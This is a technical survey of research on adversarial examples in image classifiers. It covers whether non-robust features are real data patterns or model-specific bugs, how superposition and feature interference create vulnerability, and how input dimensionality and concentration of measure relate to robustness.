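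Nakkiran raises a deeper problem, that every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition. In a dataset of black squares and white squares, for example, average brightness is a useful and very robust feature. A second function can be defined that equals average brightness on every image the dataset's distribution can produce and has the opposite sign on every other image. The two functions are equally useful because they agree on all real data, but an attacker can reverse the second by moving an image just outside the distribution. Anyone can construct such a function for any dataset, so its existence is not evidence about any particular dataset.

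The objection does not invalidate the experiments, because the networks in them did learn actual patterns. It does mean that the interesting question is which of the many possible functions a network readily learns, and the answer depends on the network as well as the data.

### Attacks that fool only one network

An attack that uses a pattern in the data should work on any network that has learned the pattern. Nakkiran therefore looked for attacks that work on one network and no other. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a dog classified as an airplane. Airplanes usually appear against a blue background, so ordinary PGD may make the dog photograph slightly bluer, which is a real clue. To keep such clues out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design (ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50), each from different random starting parameters, and made the attack minimise

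$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the airplane label. The second penalises any change that makes the other ten networks less sure that the image shows a dog. Nakkiran then tried the finished images on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack. Nakkiran also repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every class takes the label of the next class in the list, using these images as the training set. The results at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 were:

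| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Network trained on the attacked images: true labels | Same network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The modified attack works about as often as PGD on the model it was built against and almost never on other models. A network trained on its output learns the visible content with the shifted labels and little more. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 7.8% accuracy on real photographs with fixed target classes and 11.3% with random target classes, compared with 10% for guessing. They call such inputs adversarial bugs because the inputs exploit a blind spot of one trained model, not a predictive pattern in the data.

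The PGD row also qualifies an earlier result. Ilyas and colleagues found that their fixed-target network relied more on fragile patterns than on visible ones. In Nakkiran's L-infinity version, the network relied more on visible patterns, 40.4% to 23.7%, although fragile patterns again came out slightly ahead with L2 attacks. The claim that useful fragile patterns exist is therefore better supported than the claim that networks rely on them more than on visible ones.

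Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns, at least under any definition that depends only on the data. It consists of all-black and all-white images the size of CIFAR-10's, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple brightness threshold still separates the two kinds of image when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, changes of 0.01 flipped its predictions on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile as it changed its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

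A model's vulnerability can therefore be a "bug" and still come partly from the data. These images contained no non-robust features for an attacker to reverse, but their wrong labels helped make the model vulnerable.

### How many ordinary attacks are bugs?

Nakkiran's attack set out to find bugs. To see how often ordinary PGD finds them, Crawford and colleagues devised a measure that uses the same idea of comparing a network with its near-copies. For each attacked network they trained four others with the same design, data and training method but different random starting parameters, and averaged the four networks' outputs. They then computed

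$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho}$$

Here f̃ is the averaged output, a list of class probabilities, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two such lists are. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the outputs for two ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the attack's target class. A value near 1 means the attack changed the other four networks' output about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would. If the value is near 0, their output barely changed, so the attack worked only on the network it was designed to fool.

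The following table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, counting every successful attack with a value below 0.10 as a bug. The last two columns are for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method explained below.

| Budget | Standard training: robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks | Sharpness-aware: robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
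| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, 1/255, bugs make up most of the attacks that succeed against the standard network. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, they almost vanish. Their share at 1/255 depends on the cut-off, since only 23.1% of successful attacks there score below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and feature-based attacks.

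The network does have bugs at 8/255, even though the last row might suggest otherwise. Nakkiran's attack found them at that budget on 98.6% of attempts. The measure covers only the changes PGD finds, and at larger budgets these are mostly changes that also affect other networks. Crawford and colleagues suggest this is because predictive patterns in the data have the most influence on the loss during training, and therefore on the gradients PGD follows.

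Small changes to an image easily disrupt bugs. Crawford and colleagues applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked images, using the same kinds of change as in training. Ordinary PGD images, made at a budget of 16/255, kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Non-transferring images made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss, which formed a narrow pit around a bug but looked as smooth around a feature-based adversarial input as around a real photograph.

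Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that penalises narrow pits of a related kind. It resembles adversarial training, except that the perturbation e goes into the network's parameters instead of the image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|e\|\le r}L(\theta+e,x,y)\Big]$$

The training finds parameters where small shifts, up to size r, do little harm. As the table shows, it cut the share of bugs by more than half at budgets from 1/255 to 5/255, and it raised robust accuracy at 1/255 by 12.6 percentage points. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share of bugs at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and robust accuracy rose from 47.7% to 64.0%.

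Other researchers had proposed that sharpness-aware minimisation helps by teaching networks more robust features. Crawford and colleagues tested this by measuring the smallest change that also shifts the other four networks. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.013, or about 3 steps out of 255, both with and without the method. For adversarially trained networks it was 0.051, or about 13 steps. So sharpness-aware minimisation removes bugs but leaves the fragile features about as fragile as before. Since the images and labels stayed the same, the training method must be one cause of the bugs.

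The measure has a weakness, though, because the four comparison networks share the attacked network's design and training method as well as its data. If that design always produces the same flaw, all four will have it, and the measure will count an attack on the flaw as an attack on a feature of the data. Agreement between the networks rules out accidents of a single training run, but it can't show whether the cause is the data, the design or the training method.

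### Do other ways of learning use these features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the learning method, which the ensemble test keeps fixed. They reasoned that if a pattern is a real feature of photographs, other ways of learning from photographs should benefit from it too. They compared ordinary training on labels with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two distorted copies of the same image. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images.

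They trained networks by each method on images carrying either robust or non-robust features, built largely by Ilyas and colleagues' procedure of matching a trained network's second-to-last layer. They then put a simple linear classifier on top of each network and measured its accuracy. Some methods do better than others even on ordinary photographs, so Li and colleagues divided by that baseline to get the relative usefulness of a feature g under a method T:

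$$RU(g,T)=\frac{\text{accuracy when }T\text{ learns from images carrying only }g}{\text{accuracy when }T\text{ learns from the original images}}$$

If contrastive learning gave 80% accuracy from the original images and 40% from the altered ones, the relative usefulness would be 0.5. A feature's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Using ordinary labelled training, Ilyas and colleagues had found little difference in clean accuracy between the robustified images and the control images made with a standard network. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

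The comparison is not entirely even. Each non-robust image had to stay within an L2 distance of 0.5 of a randomly chosen photograph, so almost everything visible in it belongs to the wrong class. The robust images had no such limit, and their visible content matches their labels. The faint pattern in the non-robust images is useful only for predicting labels, so a method that learns by filling in hidden patches gains nothing by favouring it over the visible objects. That alone might explain why the method failed to use the pattern.

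Li and colleagues also ran an experiment in the other direction, which partly answers this objection. They extracted fragile features from the self-supervised networks, this time starting from random noise, which has no visible object to compete with those features. Images made with the contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy when another contrastive network learned from them, but 18.71% with ordinary labelled training. The network trained with labels still could not make much use of the patterns.

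Attacks also transfer poorly between different ways of learning. They transferred well between three quite different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between label-trained and contrastively trained networks, even when both were ResNet-50s. This is evidence against the idea that every good model learns the same fragile patterns from the data.

The size of the barrier depends on the attack method. At a budget of 4/255, attacking images through the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal representation of an image away from the original one, lowered it to 33.20%, and attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.78%. Some of the apparent gap between methods therefore comes from the extra components of the contrastive objective, such as its random distortions.

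### Does a feature have to work everywhere to be real?

Li and colleagues' test assumes that a real feature is one that many kinds of learner can use. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives reasons both to take this assumption seriously and to doubt it. Buckner argues that researchers have treated fragile patterns either as noise, which predicts nothing, or as signal, which belongs to the objects themselves. The patterns could also be artefacts, which arise from an interaction between the input and the method of processing and can still be useful for prediction.

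The streaks of lens flare in a photograph, for example, show where the light source was and how bright it was, but their shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing. When an engineer approximates a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the approximation overshoots next to the jump. The engineer can reliably use the overshoot to locate the jump, but not to measure the signal's height there.

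One of Buckner's proposed tests for artefacts is triangulation, a practice from sociology in which researchers study the same question with several methods and trust an answer more if the methods agree. Li and colleagues ran a very similar test, and non-robust features did badly. On this test, they look more like artefacts than real features of the objects pictured.

But triangulation can also miss features that are real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that people cannot, so asking several people would not reveal them. Buckner also warns that triangulation works only if researchers know which choices produce which features. Otherwise, they can't tell whether their methods differ in the ways that matter. Li and colleagues changed the learning objective and, for some methods, the network design too, so they can't say which change lost the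 feature.

Buckner's other test is whether intervening on a feature lets people control what they study. The test works better for the protein-folding research Buckner discusses than for photographs. Erasing either a faint pattern or the ears from a picture of a dog does nothing to the dog, so the test doesn't distinguish between these features.

Part of the dispute comes from using "real" in two senses. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features predict the labels of unaltered photographs, which is a fact about the data even if only one way of learning exploits it. Li and colleagues showed that these features aren't generally informative about images in the way that shapes and colours are. The first, narrower sense is enough to explain attacks on a classifier trained on labels, because an attacker needs only an artefact that such training reliably picks up.

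### Why the robustified images fell short

If the weakness lay wholly in the data, removing the fragile patterns from the training images should remove the weakness. The robustified dataset was meant to remove those patterns, but in Crawford and colleagues' replication, training on it gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Even at 3/255 it gave 42.2%, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training.

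Li and colleagues got similarly modest results with stronger tests. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, their supervised network trained on robustified images kept 12.37% accuracy, slightly below the 14.35% measured with PGD. Networks trained on such images by self-supervised methods did worse, with contrastive learning as low as 0.23%. Adding random flips, crops and colour changes to the training images raised robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 from 8.24% to 20.76%, while clean accuracy rose by less than five points. The effect of these routine training choices suggests that the images alone do not determine robustness.

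Li and colleagues conclude that robust features are not enough, because a network has weaknesses of its own that only an intervention such as adversarial training repairs. Crawford and colleagues reasoned that if the training images had supplied robust features and the remaining weakness belonged to the individual network, most attacks that still succeeded should be bugs, which affect only that network. At 8/255, only 9.6% were. The rest also shifted the outputs of other networks trained in the same way, which suggests that these networks had all reverted to fragile features.

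As a second check, Crawford and colleagues took a network trained on robustified images and used it to build another dataset by the same procedure. If that network had learned robust features, the new images should have looked like their labelled classes, as the first robustified set did. Instead they looked much more like the images made with a standard network, whose alterations people cannot see. This comparison was made by eye, so it is weaker evidence than the count of attacks.

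Their explanation is that a picture doesn't determine which features a network extracts from it. An adversarially trained network may recognise a frog by combining many small patterns in a way that is hard to disturb, while another network trained on the same picture can pick up those patterns but combine them in a fragile way. This fits Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's argument that robust and non-robust features are entangled.

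The evidence at 8/255 favors Crawford and colleagues' account of what goes wrong. At 3/255 the evidence is more mixed, since 40.3% of successful attacks were bugs, and faults of the individual network could explain part of the shortfall there. But the two groups disagree less than they seem to. If features depend on how a network processes its input, as Crawford and colleagues say, then cleaning the images can't make the network robust by itself, as Li and colleagues concluded.

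### More features than room

Research on superposition offers an explanation of why networks process their inputs in such a fragile way. Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the number of dimensions. Many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network stores 100 features there, some of their directions must overlap.

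Suppose feature i has activation aᵢ, meaning how strongly it is present, and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer's state h is then the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read off feature j, the network measures how far h points along vⱼ:

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is what the network needs. The sum is interference from all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j. If the features' directions were all at right angles to each other, every overlap would be zero, and so would the sum.

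On ordinary inputs, the total interference stays small because few features are present at once. For example, 100 features in 20 dimensions could have overlaps of 0.2 between every pair, positive or negative, which is about the least possible if all the overlaps are equal in size. When two other features are active at a strength of 0.5, their interference with a given feature is at most 0.2, and a network can learn to ignore readings that low. An attacker can change all 99 other features by 0.02, choosing each sign so that the effects add up. The interference is then 99 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.4, twice the most that the ordinary input could produce. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of many tiny pixel changes adding up, but here it applies to features inside the network.

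Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They could not set the amount of superposition directly, so they varied it by changing the data. When every feature is present in every input, overlap causes large reconstruction errors, and the network stores few features. When each feature is usually absent (called sparsity), two overlapping features seldom occur together, and the network stores more of them. They trained 30 networks, with the chance that a feature was present ranging from 100% down to 10%. As sparsity increased, so did superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. The exception was a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

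They then tested the reverse direction by training networks adversarially, which reduced the number of features stored per dimension at a given level of sparsity. In one pair of networks, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

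Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is weaker, because no one can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. They fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, some of them adversarially. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but any change that makes a layer's activity easier to compress could have the same effect.

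They also found that PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as would be expected if the attack worked through interference. But they had trained the autoencoders on ordinary activity, so the increase may only reflect that an autoencoder needs more features to describe unusual activity.

### How sparsity and correlation shape the interference

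Gorton and Lewis left open why adversarial training should reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of artificial network to connect their finding with non-robust features. Of the 100 features in the data, 30 were strong, with values multiplied by 6.0, and 70 were weak, with values multiplied by 0.2. The weak features represent non-robust ones because a small change to the input can overwhelm them. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while the standard network kept all 100 at the two higher levels. So adversarial training discards the features an attacker can overwhelm, which leaves fewer to store and reduces interference.

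The design makes that result hard to avoid. The attacks were 10% as long as a typical input, or about 1 with these multipliers, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Storing the weak features would therefore barely improve a network's output under such an attack. The networks also reconstruct numbers instead of predicting labels, so "non-robust" here only means weak. Elimadi shows that the two theories are compatible, but not that real networks behave this way.

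In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers, looking at which features occur together as well as how often each one occurs. In their artificial task, every input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They could therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and count only attacks that caused a misclassification without changing that label. The network first compresses its input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the directions for different classes have to overlap.

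The best attack on this network can be worked out by hand. To move an input from class j to class k, the attack changes each input value in proportion to how far that value's direction points along the line from class j's direction to class k's. The changes PGD found matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

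The correlations in the data decided how the directions were arranged. Classes whose evidence often appears together interfere most if they overlap, so training tends to place them at right angles. Without correlations, many arrangements serve equally well, and each network settles on its own. Stevinson and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starts and measured how often an attack on one also fooled another:

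| Correlation in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 33% |
| Every class linked to its neighbours in a ring | 98% |

The ring pins down almost the whole arrangement, so networks trained separately end up with the same interference and fall for the same attacks.

Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues, and Crawford and colleagues, on both sides of the older debate, all treat transfer as a sign that an attack uses a predictive pattern in the data. The ring experiment undercuts this inference. Almost every attack in it transfers, yet each works through overlaps inside the network and leaves the true label unchanged. The data's correlations forced the networks to pack features in a shared way. An attack that shifts all of Crawford and colleagues' comparison networks could work the same way and still count, under their measure, as using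 a non-robust feature.

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. For example, an attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car might also lower the score for horse and raise the score for ship. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, enough for each class to have its own direction.

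The overlaps here also depended on the data, including data from outside CIFAR-10. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes in similar ways despite different random starts, with cats close to dogs, for example. When Stevinson and colleagues started with a network already trained on more than 14 million other images, the classes ended up evenly spaced and in a different order each time. They think that networks trained from scratch agree because they all have trouble separating the same pairs of classes, and that the pretrained network no longer confuses those classes.

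However, interference in that layer does not seem to account for much of the transformers' overall vulnerability. Going from two dimensions to ten greatly reduced the overlaps and raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Among the images a network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterwards fell from about 20% to about 15%. Interference may do more harm in earlier layers, where researchers can't yet identify the features confidently. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and that attackers will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

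## Why does high-dimensional data give an attacker room to hide changes?

Even a small photograph contains thousands of input values, and researchers offer three reasons why having so many might make a model easier to fool. Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so training leaves the model's behaviour elsewhere largely unchecked. And in some high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region where the model makes mistakes. These problems have different causes and call for different remedies, although people often group them together as the "curse of dimensionality".

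### Small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial inputs rests on this effect. For a score that is a weighted sum of d input values, the largest shift an attacker can cause is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}|w\cdot\delta|\;=\;\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

Earlier researchers expected the sum of the absolute weights to grow in proportion to d, the number of inputs. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out that this overlooks how developers choose the starting weights. To keep scores at a sensible size, developers use smaller weights when there are more inputs, typically around 1/√d each. The absolute weights then add up to about d × 1/√d, or √d.

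With ε = 8/255, the attacker can therefore shift the score by about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and by about 13.9 on a 256×256 colour image, which has 196,608 values. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only 0.03 on either image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds for a broad class of deep networks with random starting weights, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50 or trained networks, so they tested trained networks by experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradients still grew with √d after standard training, and the networks became more vulnerable to PGD. Adversarial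 training weakened this growth. With a large enough training budget, the growth disappeared at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, so the networks did not have to become more vulnerable. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side turns each pixel into 64 copies. A linear model could give each copy 1/64 of the old weight, which would produce the same score for every photograph and leave the sum of the absolute weights unchanged. Standard training does not find this solution. The 64 copies always have equal values, so gradient descent changes their weights by equal amounts and never removes the random differences between their initial weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images.

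### Directions the data never use

The training data never vary in some directions, such as the differences between copied pixels. A simpler example shows how vulnerable such directions can make a model.

Suppose a linear model has 3,072 inputs, and 3,052 of them are zero in every training image. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its input, so the weights on those 3,052 inputs keep their starting values. Say each of these weights is randomly either 0.03 or −0.03, and the model gives an image of a cat a score of 1, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An attacker changes each unused input by 0.02, about 5 steps out of 255, in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 3,052 × 0.03 × 0.02, or about 1.83, to −0.83, so the model now labels the image "dog".

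Clean accuracy never reveals this problem, because the unused inputs are zero in the test images too. The attack relies on small changes adding up, as with the 900 weak features described earlier. Unlike those features, the weights on the unused inputs don't help the classifier, so a developer could delete them without lowering clean accuracy.

Many combinations of pixels hardly vary across real photographs, though few individual pixels are always zero. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) found that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variance, and 216 account for 95%.

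They also proved a version of the example for two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. The network's output changes steeply in directions the data don't use, and a single small perturbation can fool it on many inputs. The proof that this perturbation exists requires far more unused directions than neurons, so with the example's numbers it covers networks of at most eight neurons, but the result about steepness has no such limit.

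Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights reduce this kind of weakness, as does L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. In the example, a penalty that shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step would leave the unused weights at less than 1% of their original size after 5,000 steps. The attack would then move the score by about 0.01.

Longer training can also help. The usual loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the useful weights while the unused ones do not change. If the score of 1 grows to 10, a shift of 1.83 no longer changes the answer. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) therefore argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that leftover starting weights are not the main cause of attacks in unused directions.

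### On-manifold and off-manifold attacks

Haldar and colleagues treat realistic images as a thin surface, called a manifold, inside the space of all possible images. The ambient dimension D is the number of input values, and the intrinsic dimension d is the number of ways real images vary locally. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, while their three estimates of d range from 9 to about 32. For MNIST, D is 784 and the estimates range from about 13 to 38. The methods don't even rank the two datasets in the same order, so the exact values mean little, but all are far below D.

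An on-manifold attack changes an input but keeps it on the surface where real data lie, for example by redrawing part of a handwritten 5 so that it looks more like a 3. An off-manifold attack moves the input off that surface, for example by adding faint background marks that no real digit has. Haldar and colleagues expect people to notice the first kind of change but not the second. The second kind may still fool a trained model, because its boundary between classes only has to be sensible where there are data.

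Their theorem concerns data made of several clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. An observed example is

$$\tilde x = Mx+\zeta+\omega$$

Here x is the underlying signal of d numbers, and M maps it into the D-dimensional space without distorting distances. The shift ζ is random but the same for every example in a cluster, and ω is a little noise. It is as if all the photographs of one breed of cat had the same faint tint, in directions where the data otherwise never vary. The network can use this tint to recognise the cluster, so training gives it lasting weights in those directions, which an attacker can exploit by changing the tint.

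For a two-layer network trained to convergence, Haldar and colleagues prove that new examples from the same clusters are very likely to get the right label. They also prove that an off-manifold attack very probably exists with an L-infinity size of at most

$$\|z_\perp\|_\infty=O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right)$$

where g = D − d is the dimension gap, τ measures the size of the shift in each direction, and c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. As the gap grows with d fixed, this bound falls to zero, even though the assumptions require τ to shrink too. The corresponding L2 bound levels off instead. A perturbation of fixed L2 length needs less change per pixel when there are more pixels to share it, so part of the L-infinity result is accumulation again. The theorem's L-infinity bound for on-manifold attacks does not fall to zero.

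The assumptions are strong. Each cluster is flat, its examples stay close to its centre, and the centres are nearly at right angles to one another. Each centre's distance from zero also grows as √d, so raising the intrinsic dimension d moves the clusters apart. This probably helps explain why networks became more robust as d rose in a simulation with D fixed at 2,000.

Experiments with deeper networks are consistent with the theorem. When Haldar and colleagues added grey borders of increasing width to MNIST digits, the networks became easier to fool, even though the borders don't change the distances between images. They also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. As the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, the networks became more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks, although one estimate of the intrinsic dimension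 rose only from 29 to 31. In simulations, smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation helped only slightly, as one would expect if networks learn off-manifold weights from the clusters' shifts.

A classifier that ignored the grey border would be as robust as before. The border can lead training to produce a fragile network, but a robust one is still possible.

### Concentration of measure

A third line of research looks for limits that apply to every classifier. It relies on concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional distributions in which almost all the probability lies close to any reasonably large set.

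On a globe with a radius of 1, the northern hemisphere covers half the surface, and adding every point within 0.1 of it raises the coverage to about 55%. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,000 dimensions, this step raises the coverage to at least 99.6%. A hemisphere is the best case for a defender, because any other region that covers half the sphere expands at least as much. So if a classifier labels half of the 1,000-dimensional sphere "dog", almost every cat on the sphere is within 0.1 of a point labeled "dog", whatever the shape of the boundary.

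Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. One class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. Using the PGD attack, they still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on it, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

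Every altered point stayed on its original sphere, so these were on-manifold attacks. The data also vary in 499 of the 500 dimensions, so there is almost no dimension gap. Unused directions therefore can't explain this result.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

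where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the lowest share p of a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23. Making the model 100,000 times more accurate only roughly doubles its distance from an error. Several networks came close to this limit.

The bound does not apply to a model with no errors, and such a model exists for this dataset. A simple network that sums squared terms, trained on an unlimited supply of points, learned a perfect boundary that left no adversarial inputs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a near-perfect robust classifier for the same spheres.

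Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors and moved from spheres to images, treated as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class c. Then a random image from class c is either misclassified already or has an adversarial input within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

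$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected the bound to this form in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. U_c is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the images were spread evenly over the whole cube, U_c would be 1, and at least 99.3% of them would be vulnerable at ε = 1.

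But images spread evenly over the cube are random noise. If a class instead used only 90% of the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, its density would be 1/0.9³⁰⁷², which is more than 10¹⁴⁰. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 10, twenty times the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

Real classes appear to be packed much more tightly than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class in three image collections. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average side of the box was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96, where 1 is the full range of a pixel. At such high densities, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an attack falls below zero, so it gives no information. The measurements are rough because each seed class had only 300 original photographs, and the rest were rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies. Still,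 the bound fails by such a large margin that better measurements would be unlikely to change the result.

Tight packing doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart, which is generally impractical to check for real images. On MNIST, the geometry of the digits permits much more robustness than one ordinary network had. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. The network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but an average distance of only 1.3.

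### Is dimension itself to blame?

Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. With standard training, classifiers for the larger images were far easier to fool. But they proved that enlarging the images does not make the best possible classifier easier to fool. If each pixel becomes a b by b block, the L2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b, as does the L2 length of the image.

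A classifier for the enlarged digits can average each b-by-b block back into one pixel and then apply the best classifier for the small digits. Averaging shrinks any L2 change by at least a factor of b, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra pixels. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, tolerating about twice the change each time the image width doubled, so the extra vulnerability of networks with standard training came from how they were trained.

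In a second comparison, Shafahi and colleagues kept the number of inputs almost constant. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, which gives 3,136 values, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much more vulnerable than those trained on MNIST, under both standard and adversarial training. The team attributes this to the greater complexity of photographs, which vary in more ways than digits and so are less densely packed. An earlier proof by Amsaleg and colleagues, summarised in *GradID* (2025), also links higher intrinsic dimension to a smaller safety margin. But photographs and digits differ in many other ways, including how far apart the classes are, so this comparison alone can't establish that complexity is the cause.

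Ilyas and colleagues argue that concentration does not explain their findings either. A limit that applies to every classifier can't explain why standard training produced a much more robust network from the robustified images than from the originals, or why networks could learn to classify real photographs by training on images that look mislabelled. Concentration might still limit how robust a classifier can be, but these networks were well below that limit, since adversarial training did far better on the same test.

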